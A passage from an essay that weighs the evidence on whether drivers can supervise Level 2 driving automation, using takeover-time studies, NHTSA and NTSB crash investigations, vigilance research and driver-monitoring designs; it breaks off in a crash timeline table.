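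### Waiting for the car or braking first

A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake for a stopped vehicle uses up the spare time they have to brake themselves. Always braking first is safe, but the driver then gains little from the automation.

This dilemma gets worse the more often the car has to stop. On a motorway, a stationary vehicle in the lane is rare, so a driver can take over every time one appears and still leave almost all the driving to the system. In town, there may be a red light, a stop sign or a queue every few hundred metres, and a driver who brakes first for all of them is more or less driving by hand. The correction window is also shortest in town.

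A driver could wait a little and still plan to stop without emergency braking, slowing at 5 metres per second squared instead of 8. That leaves 2.0 seconds minus *t* on the motorway and 1.0 second minus *t* in town. A surprised driver who needs 1.3 seconds can't do this in town. Holding a foot over the brake pedal saves the 0.15 to 0.3 seconds it normally takes to move it there.

A longer window also helps less than the formula suggests, because drivers take over later when they have more time. Mole and colleagues found that for every additional second before the car would leave the road, drivers took over about 0.64 seconds later. By their fitted line, drivers responded after about 1.6 seconds on average when a failure allowed three seconds, and after about 2.9 when it allowed five, so only about a third of the extra two seconds remained when they took over. These were steering failures,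 though the researchers cite a similar pattern in braking when adaptive cruise control fails silently.

On real roads, drivers seem to judge the car against their own way of driving. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from Level 2 systems. They fitted a model of human braking to what drivers did after taking over, then compared the model with what the car had done beforehand. They compared the two using "looming", the speed at which the gap to the vehicle ahead is closing divided by the size of the gap. A car travelling at 30 metres per second, 150 metres from a stationary vehicle, has a looming of 0.2 per second. For every 0.01 per second by which the car's looming exceeded the model's, the odds of the driver taking over in the next quarter of a second rose by about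 20 percent.

This suggests that drivers step in when the car is braking later than they would. This rule is sensible, but it works best if the driver and the car have similar habits. A driver who likes to brake early will keep interrupting a system that brakes late, while one who usually brakes late may not notice a problem until well after the car should have started braking. The measure improved predictions of takeovers only modestly, so drivers were evidently responding to other things as well.

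Another way out of the dilemma is to let the driver see the failure before the car is due to brake. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulator with 48 drivers. On the windscreen, some drivers saw coloured boxes around the objects the system had detected, some saw the car's planned path for the next three to five seconds, and some saw both. If a pedestrian had no box, or the planned path ran through the pedestrian, the system had missed them. The boxes did most to improve drivers' awareness of the situation, and better awareness went with better takeovers.

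At 30 metres per second, a path drawn five seconds ahead reaches 150 metres. A system braking at 3 metres per second squared needs the same distance to stop, so the path would not warn the driver about a stationary vehicle before the system should start braking. A missing box might, if the system normally detects vehicles from further away than that. Either display would help less with the hidden hazards in the experiment, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle that itself came into view only about 70 metres away.

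### What NHTSA found in Autopilot crashes

NHTSA has measured how long hazards were visible in real crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older Level 2 system. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the investigation, which preceded a recall of the system. Investigators studied 446 crashes from January 2018 to August 2022 in detail, using onboard video, data logs and other records. In 143 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, object or person in its path. For 109 of these, they had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

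| Hazard visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

The investigators also looked at what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82 percent of them, the driver braked less than one second before the crash or not at all. The same was true of steering in 78 percent.

At 108 km/h, a car travels 150 metres in five seconds, which is also the distance it needs to stop when braking at 3 metres per second squared. In 59 of the 109 crashes, the hazard was probably in view by the time a car braking at that rate would have needed to start, and often well before. A surprised driver who needs 1.3 seconds to react can stop from that speed if the hazard appears about 3.2 seconds before impact, so some of the 42 drivers in the middle group had enough time and others did not.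 The remaining eight had almost no chance of stopping from motorway speed, although NHTSA points out that prompt action could still have made their crashes less severe.

The agency concluded that the drivers were not sufficiently engaged. One of its examples is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, in which a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. The investigators judged that an attentive driver would have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

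More than half of the hazards in these crashes were in view for at least five seconds, even though a sample of crashes should over-represent sudden hazards, since watching drivers presumably avoid long-visible ones more easily. This suggests that most such crashes don't happen because hazards appear too late.

The figures don't measure how often a watching driver succeeds, because they leave out every error that a driver corrected in time. They also leave out some crashes, because Tesla receives data mostly from crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device. Airbags deploy in 18 percent of the crashes that US police record.

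A more serious limit for the time premise is that NHTSA measured how long the hazard was visible, not how long the driver could see that the system had failed. Suppose a driver sees a stopped lorry 12 seconds ahead at 108 km/h. If the car normally brakes at 3 metres per second squared, the first sign of failure is that it hasn't started braking seven seconds later, with five seconds left before impact. In town, that sign comes with 2.5 seconds left. A driver who is checking the system, waits for that sign and then reacts slowly will appear in the data just as a daydreamer does, as someone who braked late for a hazard that had been visible for 12 seconds. The Volvo test drivers who watched an object and hit it because they expected the car to act would also have been counted in the 82 percent.

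The time premise fits another group of crashes better. In 53 of the 446 crashes, the Tesla lost traction on a wet or otherwise slippery road while Autopilot was steering. Once the car left the centre of the lane, it was generally out of the lane almost immediately. But a person steering by hand can also lose control on a wet road, and the figures don't show how many of these drivers would have lost control without Autopilot.

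### Responses to an alarm and to silence

Most experiments on taking over from automation begin with an alarm, which signals the driver to act and gives researchers a clear point to measure from. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers from conditional automation and defines takeover time as the time from the takeover request to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking.

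Liang and colleagues cite a large analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, though the averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average for 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers was 1.14 seconds. In most studies, a minority of drivers took far longer than the average. Liang and colleagues therefore warn against designing a car around the mean, since the slowest drivers are the most likely to run out of time.

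If *t* were 2.72 seconds, the driver in the model would have 0.4 seconds to spare at 108 km/h and would be more than a second too late in town. But takeover time after an alarm is a poor substitute for *t*. Many people in these experiments were reading, watching a video or talking on the phone, and some had to look up and work out what was happening. A checker is already watching the road, which should make them faster, but they have no alarm and must first decide that something is wrong.

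In the studies that Liang and colleagues compare, researchers recommend time budgets of 5 to 15 seconds. On average, these budgets allowed drivers about 2.7 seconds to take over and another 6 seconds to deal with the situation. A Level 2 driver in the model has 5 seconds on the motorway and 2.5 seconds in town between the first sign of failure and the impact. The recommended budgets are for people who may look away, so a watching driver needs less time. But they suggest how much time people need to take over calmly instead of just avoiding a crash.

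There is less evidence on silent failures, in which the automation fails without a takeover request. Wang and colleagues think these are probably more common at Level 2 than failures with a request, even though most research has concentrated on the latter. They cite one experiment in which drivers braked later after a silent failure than in manual driving. Mole and colleagues report that people in laboratories respond to silent steering failures within about one to two seconds when the need to respond is obvious and urgent. They also found that responses varied more from trial to trial in the same person than between people. Their model, which includes this variation, predicts many unsafe outcomes in plausible failures.

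The type of hazard matters too. *When Context Dominates* (Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues, 2026) compared two hazards in a simulator experiment, pedestrians and crashed vehicles in the road. Drivers' manoeuvres were longer and more variable with pedestrians, and the type of hazard affected their control of the car more than a conversation or a memory task did. A single value of *t* for every error would therefore be misleading.

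Wang and Zhou's recordings come closer to ordinary supervision, because many of the drivers took over without a request. They examined 6,206 takeovers in which the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the system disengaged in 65.6 percent of cases, but the median lead was only 0.08 seconds. The order depends partly on how each system responds to the pedals and the wheel.

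Taking over did not end the danger at once. In 78.5 percent of the 2,031 cases where the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged, the time to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the previous five. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. Wang and Zhou caution that this interval is not a reaction time, since it also reflects how braking force builds up and what the other vehicle does. Even so, a driver who has started to react still needs some margin.

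Their data also suggest that the model overestimates how hard drivers brake in an emergency. In 323 of the 749 safety-critical takeovers, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle in its path. The median peak braking soon after takeover in these cases was 3.3 metres per second squared, and only 17 percent of drivers exceeded 5. Perhaps gentle braking was enough in most of them. But if drivers are reluctant to brake at the model's rate of 8 even when they have to, they have less time than the formula implies.

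These recordings include only drivers who took over, so their bias is the opposite of that in NHTSA's crashes. The drivers may also be unusually watchful, because the recordings come from cars running openpilot, independent driver-assistance software that can also log what a factory system does. Neither dataset gives the proportion of errors that a watching driver corrects in time.

The evidence is still enough to reject the general claim that a watching driver has too little time to correct an autopilot. A driver who sees a stationary vehicle far ahead on a dry, straight motorway has enough time to stop if they brake without much hesitation. The claim is much stronger for steering errors, hazards that appear suddenly and stops in town, where the driver may have only a fraction of a second to decide that the car is not going to brake.

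### The Xiaomi crash in Anhui

An alarm can also come too late to help much. On the night of 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui, China, killing three people. Roadworks had closed part of the road, and barriers redirected traffic into the opposite carriageway. Xiaomi later published a log of the events, which Zhu reproduces in *Xiaomi SU7 electric vehicle crash in Anhui leaves 3 dead*.

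| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27:17 | Assisted driving starts, speed 116 km/h |
| 22:28:17 | Mild distraction alert |
| 22:36:48 | Warning to hold the steering wheel |
| 22:44:24 | Obstacle alert; the car starts to slow |
| 22:44:25 | Driver takes control, steers 22 degrees left, brake pedal at 31% |
| 22:44:26 | Driver steers 1 degree right, brake pedal at 38% |
| 22:44:26–28 | Car hits the barrier |
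| 22:44:28 | Automatic emergency call starts |

The driver took control about one second after the alert, which is quick compared with drivers in the takeover experiments. The car hit the barrier two to four seconds after the alert, still travelling at an estimated 97 km/h.

We can't tell from the log whether harder braking would have prevented the crash. A driver who reacts after one second and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs about 97 metres to stop from 116 km/h. The car covered between 60 and 120 metres between the alert and the impact, depending on where in that two-second range the impact fell. An emergency stop might have worked if the distance was near 120 metres, but not if it was near 60.

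The log also does not show when the driver could first have seen the barriers or the roadworks signs. A driver who was watching the road might have slowed down before the alert. The system had already warned the driver twice for inattention or for not holding the wheel firmly, but the second warning came more than seven minutes before the crash. The data are preliminary and come from the manufacturer, and the car's owner, who was not in it, told a newspaper that he was sceptical of the company's account. If the log is accurate, the driver responded promptly to the alarm but still had far less time than the researchers in the takeover studies recommend.

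### When an intervention does harm

A driver's intervention can also make things worse, since the driver's input overrides the system even when the driver is wrong. NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026) gives preliminary findings on one such crash, in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla Model 3 was travelling along a residential street with FSD engaged when the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator pedal all the way down. The street ended at a junction where the car had to turn right. The car went straight on and crashed into a house at more than 70 mph (about 113 km/h), in an area with a 30 mph limit, killing a woman inside. The driver had told police that the self-driving software was on, according to Fortune (2026).

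The NTSB has not said why the driver pressed the accelerator, and it was still investigating every aspect of the crash when it published these findings. The pedal data would look the same whether the driver had meant to brake, had meant to accelerate or had not been in control of the foot, so they do not establish that this was a hurried correction that went wrong. They do show that a person can override a Level 2 system instantly and completely, without necessarily making the outcome safer.

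NHTSA's Autopilot investigation has better evidence about interventions that go wrong. In 55 of the 446 crashes that the agency studied in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering by turning the wheel, perhaps without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. The car then drifted out of its lane with nobody steering it properly. In 43 of these cases it crashed less than five seconds after the override. The agency blames a combination of inattentive drivers and Tesla's design. In rival systems that it tested, lane centring resumed automatically after the driver steered for a moment.

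Drivers who have too little time can also respond too violently. Liang and colleagues cite research in which tight time budgets produced quick but poor takeovers, because drivers tended to overreact. Mole and colleagues measured how sharply people steered after a silent failure. Their fitted curve shows that drivers turned the wheel about 80 percent more when they had half as much time before the car would leave the road. Much of that increase was necessary, since a car closer to the edge needs a sharper correction, but a sharp correction is risky on a slippery road or beside another vehicle.

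Sometimes the correct response is the opposite of a driver's instinct. Cars occasionally brake hard for an obstacle that isn't there, and the driver may have to press the accelerator to override the braking. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* simulated this with a lorry following close behind, so that stopping was dangerous. Twenty-five of the 32 participants failed to override the braking, although half of the 32 had received written instructions beforehand on how to do it.

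## Whether a person can keep watching for hours

A driver who has three seconds to correct the car can use them only if they are already watching. The attention premise is that nobody can keep watching for hours. Psychologists began studying this problem long before cars could steer themselves, because radar operators had much the same job during the Second World War.

### Mackworth's clock

British airmen hunted German submarines over the Bay of Biscay by watching a radar screen for small blips. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

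In an experiment Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps, one per second. Occasionally it skipped a step, which they had to report. Shalev, in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, gives the rate as 12 skips in 20 minutes. Some people watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

After the first half-hour, people missed more skips. The National Academies put the fall in accuracy at about 10 percent, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. People who took the break did as well afterwards as at the start. In another version, a telephone message after an hour urged people to try harder, which sharply improved their performance. Warning people beforehand that more skips were likely at a certain time made no difference.

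In later experiments on this vigilance decrement, performance usually stopped declining after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of the decline came in the first 15. The decline therefore starts well before the "hours" in the attention premise, but it does not continue throughout them. Shalev concludes that people cannot maintain performance over long periods. That is fair if it means performance without any decline, but someone who has become 10 percent worse at noticing a signal still notices most of the signals they noticed before.

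The size of the decline depends on the task. People miss more signals when the signals are rare, faint or brief, or when they can't predict where and when one will appear. A stationary vehicle on a straight road is large and stays in view for many seconds, which helps the driver, but it is also rare and unpredictable. In some experiments, people monitored 6 to 36 sources for several hours with little or no decline, though they missed signals throughout. In another, people who had practised until detection became automatic didn't get worse over time either. Most drivers have had years of practice at spotting brake lights, but hardly any have practised spotting an autopilot that is failing to brake.

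Watchers can also see a signal but not report it, because they want more evidence first. The National Academies conclude that the decline often happens because people learn how rare the signals are and become more reluctant to report one.

Such caution can be rational. Suppose that *p* is the probability that the car is failing, before the driver considers what it is doing now. An ideal supervisor would intervene once the evidence favoured a failure over normal operation by a ratio of at least

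(1 − *p*)/*p* × (cost of a needless intervention ÷ cost of a missed failure)

If a missed failure is 1,000 times as bad as a needless intervention and *p* is one in 1,000, the ratio is about 1, so the supervisor should act as soon as the evidence favours a failure. If *p* is one in a million, the ratio is about 1,000, so the supervisor of a car that fails less often should wait for much stronger evidence, which takes time to arrive on the road. The Volvo test drivers who looked at an object and hit it, because they expected the car to act, may have waited for roughly this reason.

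### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which is mainly about industrial plants, Bainbridge explained why a more reliable machine can leave its supervisor less ready to take over. Engineers automate a plant because they consider its operators slow and unreliable. They then leave the operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate, including watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

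Automation makes people worse at these tasks. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may be out of practice when a failure occurs. Taking over then also requires more skill than usual, because something has already gone wrong. Operators also know less about the current situation. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for this.

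Bainbridge also cites Mackworth's work to claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. She calls monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible", which overstates Mackworth's results, since they showed that performance declined but did not collapse. A better-supported point is that automation can hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, lane centring might steer against the pull of a soft tyre, so the driver feels nothing until the system reaches its limit.

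Her final irony is that the most successful systems, which seldom need a human, may require the most training. A driver needs only an ordinary licence to use a Level 2 car.

Her argument applies to some parts of driving better than others. A plant operator has to work out the state of the process from many readings, whereas a driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen in a few seconds. Drivers who still do much of their driving by hand will also keep their skills. The problem of attention applies more directly, since a driver whose car never seems to fail has little reason to keep checking it.

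### Fatigue, underload and trust

A supervising driver can stop watching for any of three reasons. Sustained watching may tire the driver by using up mental resources faster than they recover. Supervision may instead give the driver too little to do, which psychologists call underload, so that the mind wanders. Or the driver may have learned from experience that the car doesn't need watching, which researchers often call complacency.

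The mechanisms predict different things about when attention will fail.

| Mechanism | First ten minutes | Second hour | Sixth month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fatigue | Good, but starting to fall | Poor, unless the driver has taken a break | Same as the first month, since each drive starts afresh |
| Underload | Good in traffic, soon poor on an empty road | Poor on an empty road, better once traffic thickens | Slightly worse, as the novelty wears off |
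| Learned trust | Good in a new owner, poor in an experienced one | Much the same as in the first ten minutes | Worst, unless a recent error has alarmed the driver |

A coffee stop should therefore help a driver who is tired, but not one whose attention slips because they trust the autopilot. Giving drivers more to do should help those who have too little to do, but it should make tired drivers more tired.

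Several overlapping causes can make a driver less watchful. George and colleagues describe complacency as over-reliance on the automation, but they link the resulting loss of vigilance to underload, or having too little to do, as drivers go from controlling the car to monitoring it. They also cite research showing that people feel less responsible for what a machine does as it takes over more of the work, which might make drivers less motivated to watch.

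### Forty minutes in a simulator

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, tested whether Mackworth's result holds for people supervising a car. Twenty-two young adults sat in a simulator for 40 minutes while the car steered and kept its speed. They passed vehicles stopped at junctions and had to press a button on the steering wheel whenever they saw one in a dangerous position, which the automation could not detect.

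Participants detected 30 percent fewer hazards at the end of the drive than at the beginning and tended to react more slowly, according to the press release *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018). Afterwards they described the monitoring as difficult and stressful, which suggests fatigue more than underload, though boredom can be stressful too.

The three researchers tested the two explanations against each other in a follow-up with 60 drivers. Some drivers passed a stopped vehicle every four seconds and others every two. The busier drivers did worse, whereas underload would have made them do better. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that accuracy fell by 7 to 21 percent over the drive. Even in the first ten minutes, drivers detected at best about 88 percent of the hazards. Most of the decline came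 between the first ten minutes and the second ten, and performance changed little after that.

This is good evidence that watching for hazards is tiring, but the task resembled Mackworth's clock more than motorway driving. Each vehicle appeared out of fog and stayed visible for about a third of a second, and a dangerous one differed from a safe one only in that its front end stuck out 38 centimetres into the lane. According to the National Academies, people really do become worse at seeing when events come rapidly and signals are hard to distinguish. Cabrall et al. (2016) compared classic vigilance research with experiments on driving, found little overlap, and called for tests with more features of real driving.

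On a quiet motorway, underload (having too little to do) may matter more than overload. In *Vigilance Decrement and Passive Fatigue Caused by Monotony in Automated Driving*, a simulator study from the Technical University of Munich, people monitored a partially automated car on a deliberately monotonous motorway drive. The researchers point to several signs that passive monitoring can reduce vigilance even though it demands little effort. Both explanations could be right, depending on whether conditions make the drive demanding, as fog does, or monotonous.

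Attention also fades in manual driving. *Vigilance Decrement During On-Road Partially Automated Driving Across Four Systems*, by Biondi, McDonnell and colleagues, cites research in which people driving manually did worse on detection tasks as time passed. A decline during supervision therefore does not by itself show that supervising is harder than driving. But a later experiment by Greenlee's group, *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), supports the view that it is harder to stay attentive when supervising a car than when driving one.

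### Four weeks on the road

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and MIT's AgeLab studied 20 volunteers for a month as they got used to driver assistance, because a 40-minute experiment can't show how trust develops over weeks. The researchers recorded how often the volunteers took both hands off the wheel or turned their attention to things like a phone or the console controls (ETSC, *US study shows drivers let their focus slip*, 2020).

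IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers were at first about as engaged with Pilot Assist, Volvo's Level 2 system, as with adaptive cruise control or manual driving. After a month with Pilot Assist, they were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control alone had a smaller effect.

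Learned trust explains this pattern best, because fatigue and underload should both affect a driver on the first day, when IIHS found almost no effect. But the trial was small, and a driver can take their hands off the wheel while still watching the road. The count also leaves out drivers who daydream while looking straight ahead with both hands on the wheel.

A second Volvo trial, which IIHS reported in 2024, had a less clear-cut result. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* compared the first and second halves of a four-week period for groups of 10, 10 and 9 people. According to CarExpert's *Study shows how new car safety tech is driving people to distraction*, one group had the standard system, one had improved lane centring and one had updated attention reminders. The first two groups were more often distracted while using Pilot Assist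 in the second half than in the first.

The third group did not change, but its members were distracted more than 30 percent of the time throughout, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. They may have learned to trust the car within days, or had too little to do from the start. IIHS could not say whether the software changes caused the differences between the groups.

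In a separate trial, 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles on Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to *Drivers more likely to be distracted while using partial automation tech*, a Reuters report. That is about one warning every five kilometres, or every three minutes at 100 km/h. An attentive driver can also trigger a warning by holding the wheel too lightly, so a warning doesn't always mean that the driver had stopped watching. Drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel.

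None of these trials lasted long enough to show what happens by the sixth month. Elon Musk has said that serious Autopilot accidents almost always involve experienced users, and that the problem is complacency more than misunderstanding of the system. But experienced users presumably also drive most Autopilot miles, so this doesn't show that they crash more often per mile.

The design of the system may also affect how much drivers disengage. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the automation off. In an IIHS survey, owners of these cars were 40 to 48 percent less likely than others to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*. This fits the underload explanation, since these drivers still have something to do. The evidence is weak, because people who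 like to steer may choose such cars, and the survey did not observe how they drive.

### One accident in two million kilometres

The better the system, the longer the driver has to wait for an error. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin cite German statistics for 2005 to 2009, in which cars had about one accident involving injury per 1.46 million km. They suppose that a safer autonomous car might have one about every 2 million km.

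Someone who drives 15,000 km a year would take about 133 years to drive 2 million km. At 100 km/h, that distance means 20,000 hours of watching, or roughly ten years of full-time work. If such accidents happen at random, about 69 percent of people who drive for 50 years will never have one.

The table compares this with other tasks, all at 100 km/h. The Autopilot figure comes from an MIT study of Tesla drivers, and the figure for one error a year is for the hypothetical car that seems faultless for months.

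| What the person is waiting for | Average distance between events | Average time between events |
|---|---|---|
| A skip of Mackworth's pointer | – | 100 seconds |
| A "tricky situation" on Autopilot | 21 km | 13 minutes |
| One potentially fatal error a year | 15,000 km | 150 hours |
| An accident, as the philosophers suppose | 2,000,000 km | 20,000 hours |

Mackworth's volunteers got worse at detecting a signal that came 720,000 times as often as the accident in the last row. No experiment can reproduce a 20,000-hour wait, so applying his findings to a car that goes that long between accidents is an extrapolation. It probably understates the difficulty, because people miss a larger share of signals as the signals become rarer.

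The calculated wait may also be too long because a car that has an accident every 2 million km presumably makes many smaller errors in between, such as braking late or hesitating at a junction, and these could keep the driver alert. But a watching driver could not have prevented every accident, so the wait for a preventable one is longer than the wait for an accident of any kind.

*Vigilance and Sustained Attention*, an unsigned online summary, describes a 1996 experiment by Molloy and Parasuraman in which people watched an automated system that failed once in 30 minutes. People who also had to steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. People who only had to monitor the system noticed it equally well in both periods. A driver who only supervises an autopilot resembles this second group, but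 many drives last longer than the 30 minutes tested.

Watching can be worthwhile for society even if it almost never makes a difference for an individual driver. A million people who each drive 15,000 km a year would together have about 7,500 of the accidents the philosophers describe every year. If their attention prevented only one in ten, it would prevent 750 a year, which is a reason to ask drivers to watch even though it doesn't make them better at watching.

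### The Tesla drivers who stayed vigilant

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (Fridman and colleagues, 2019) provides the best evidence against the attention premise. It uses data from the *MIT Advanced Vehicle Technology Study* (2017), which recorded video, sound and vehicle data from ordinary driving over long periods. The Tesla drivers in the sample drove 323,384 miles, 34.8 percent of them on Autopilot.

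Fridman and colleagues examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot disengaged and identified 8,729 "tricky situations", which could in theory have led to a crash. Several people reviewed the recordings and judged that the driver had anticipated the problem or responded in time in every case. The researchers call this functional vigilance, which includes both noticing critical signals and choosing sensibly when to let the car drive.

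*MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the news site Slashdot, gives a slightly lower total of 8,682 situations. It reports that drivers acted before the problem arose in 90.6 percent of them and responded promptly to an existing problem in 4.5 percent, while the rest fell into another category. Most of these drivers were therefore avoiding trouble they could see coming, and only about 390 cases show how they dealt with trouble that had already begun.

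A driver who succeeds 8,729 times out of 8,729 could still have a true failure rate as high as about one in 2,900, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. With a tricky situation every 21 km, that would mean one failure every 60,000 km, or one every four years for someone who drives 15,000 km a year on Autopilot. Based on the 390 or so prompt responses alone, the failure rate could be as high as one in 130.

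A more serious problem is that the researchers looked for tricky situations among disengagements. If a driver was looking at a phone while the car approached a hazard and the car happened to handle it, Autopilot stayed on and the researchers did not count the lapse. They would have counted a lapse that ended in a crash, but the dataset contained no crashes.

The sample may also have been unusually careful. In The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users*, the journalist Edward Niedermeyer points out that the study recruited Tesla owners partly through online forums, where many members were fans of the company or owned its shares. Drivers who borrowed a car from MIT passed a background check and received more training than an ordinary customer. Niedermeyer discloses a personal dispute with Fridman, but several of the limitations he lists come from Fridman's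 own paper, in which the researchers acknowledged that their drivers were tech-savvy, that the sample included no high-risk groups such as teenagers, and that problems might emerge over longer periods.

They also suggested that Autopilot's imperfections may have kept its drivers alert. This may be the main reason their result differs from Mackworth's. A driver who meets a tricky situation every 13 minutes has little chance to become bored or to conclude that the car needs no help. These drivers also drove nearly two-thirds of their miles by hand, which would have kept their skills fresh. The study shows that people can supervise a system that often needs correction, but it provides little evidence about a system that fails once a year.

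Later work with data from the same MIT programme is less reassuring. Input's *Tesla's Autopilot makes drivers less attentive to the road* describes a study of where drivers looked around the time they switched Autopilot off themselves, in 290 cases. Drivers looked away from the road or did something unrelated to driving more often with Autopilot than without it, according to InsideEVs' *New Tesla Autopilot Attention Study*. This doesn't contradict the earlier finding outright, because drivers can look away often and still look back in time. But it means that functional vigilance falls well short of the constant watching that the monitoring duty requires.

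### Pilots, train drivers and driving instructors

Airline pilots supervise an autopilot for hours, and the public trusts them to do it, but they have more training than drivers and, above all, more time to react. They practise rare failures in simulators and usually share the work with a second pilot. If the autopilot fails at cruising altitude, they often have minutes to work out what has happened. Scientific American's *What NASA Could Teach Tesla about Autopilot's Limits* quotes the NASA researcher Casner, who says that a driver has one second when something "pops up in front of your car" and needs faster reactions than a fighter pilot. One second is a fair estimate when a van swerves to reveal a stopped car, but too pessimistic for a hazard visible from far off.

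Bainbridge set a similar limit. She thought people could take over by hand if they could leave the process alone for several minutes while they think. When they have less time, they can sometimes gain more by using responses they have practised until automatic. If a failure develops within seconds, the system must respond automatically and reliably. If engineers can't make it do so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they shouldn't build the process. She counted nuclear reactors among the fast cases and aircraft among the slower ones. By her standard, a car that fails to brake for a stationary vehicle is a fast case.

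Training and motivation don't eliminate the problem either, as the radar crews over the Bay of Biscay showed. Researchers have also found a vigilance decrement in semi-automated train operation. Train drivers have some advantages over people supervising a car. They run on a fixed track and know where the signals are, which makes the signals easier to notice, whereas a motorist can't know in advance where the next stationary vehicle will be.

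Driving instructors have the most similar job, since they watch someone else drive on ordinary roads and may have only a second or two to brake. But their pupils make mistakes all the time, which keeps instructors busy and gives them no reason to trust the pupil's driving. A lesson usually lasts an hour or two, and instructors can rest before the next one. Someone supervising a very good autopilot is more like an instructor who sits beside an excellent driver every day for years, waiting for a single mistake.

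## Whether driver monitoring makes the duty achievable

Carmakers argue that if people cannot stay alert for hours, the car can monitor them and sound a warning whenever their attention slips. Drivers would then only have to respond to an occasional reminder, which most people can do. This works if the sensors can detect when a driver has stopped paying attention, and if the warning brings the driver's attention back in time.

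### What the sensors measure

The simpler kind of sensor measures the twisting force the driver's hands apply to the steering wheel. If it registers none for a set time, the car tells the driver to hold the wheel. The sensor can't detect where the driver is looking, and some systems have let drivers steer very little. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) mentions an earlier Tesla crash in Williston, Florida. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and registered the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds.

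A gaze camera comes closer to measuring attention. In the 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E, a camera on the steering column follows the driver's eyes and head. Software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the infotainment screen, a side window or the footwell, and only the windscreen counts as the road. A driver who looks elsewhere for five continuous seconds, in which the car travels 150 metres at 108 km/h, gets a visual warning and a chime. If the driver is looking at the instrument panel, a message appears there first and the chime follows three seconds later. If the driver still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning the driver can feel, and finally brakes to 10 km/h or a complete stop.

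BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, lets drivers take both hands off the wheel on approved motorways, where only a camera monitors them. In its other mode, drivers must also keep their hands on the wheel, and the car warns them after 15 seconds without steering input.

The camera tracks where drivers are looking, so it can miss a driver who is daydreaming with their eyes on the road. UN Regulation 171 requires drivers to stay engaged at all times, but UNECE concedes that a daydreaming driver can breach this duty without the system detecting it. Drivers may also look straight at a hazard and expect the car to deal with it, as some of the Volvo test drivers did.

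A look at the road can also be too short to be useful. The NTSB cites two laboratory studies in which people saw very brief clips of road scenes. In one, half the scenes contained a hazard, and people needed less than half a second to judge 80 percent of the scenes correctly. In the other, only 1 percent contained a hazard, and people missed sudden, obvious hazards in 57 percent of trials. Hazards such as stationary vehicles on a motorway are presumably even rarer.

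Ford did not design the Mach-E's camera to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. The car has a separate drowsiness detector, but it measures how unsteadily the driver steers, so it can't operate while the car is steering itself.

### San Antonio: an alert with eight seconds left

Moments before the crash in San Antonio on 24 February 2024, a Chevrolet ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped Honda. If the Chevrolet had been blocking the view of the Honda, the Ford's driver would have had only a few seconds to react.

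The NTSB concluded that this did not happen. The Chevrolet's driver estimated that she changed lanes 5 to 15 seconds before the crash, and the investigators found that the Ford had not been directly behind her. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view of the Honda from 1,300 feet (about 400 metres) away. At the Ford's speed of 74.7 mph (120 km/h), that gave its driver about 12 seconds.

The car's records show roughly what he did with them.

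| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 s | Alert for looking away from the road for at least 5 seconds |
| 12 s | Honda comes into clear view |
| 8 s | Another alert for looking away for at least 5 seconds |
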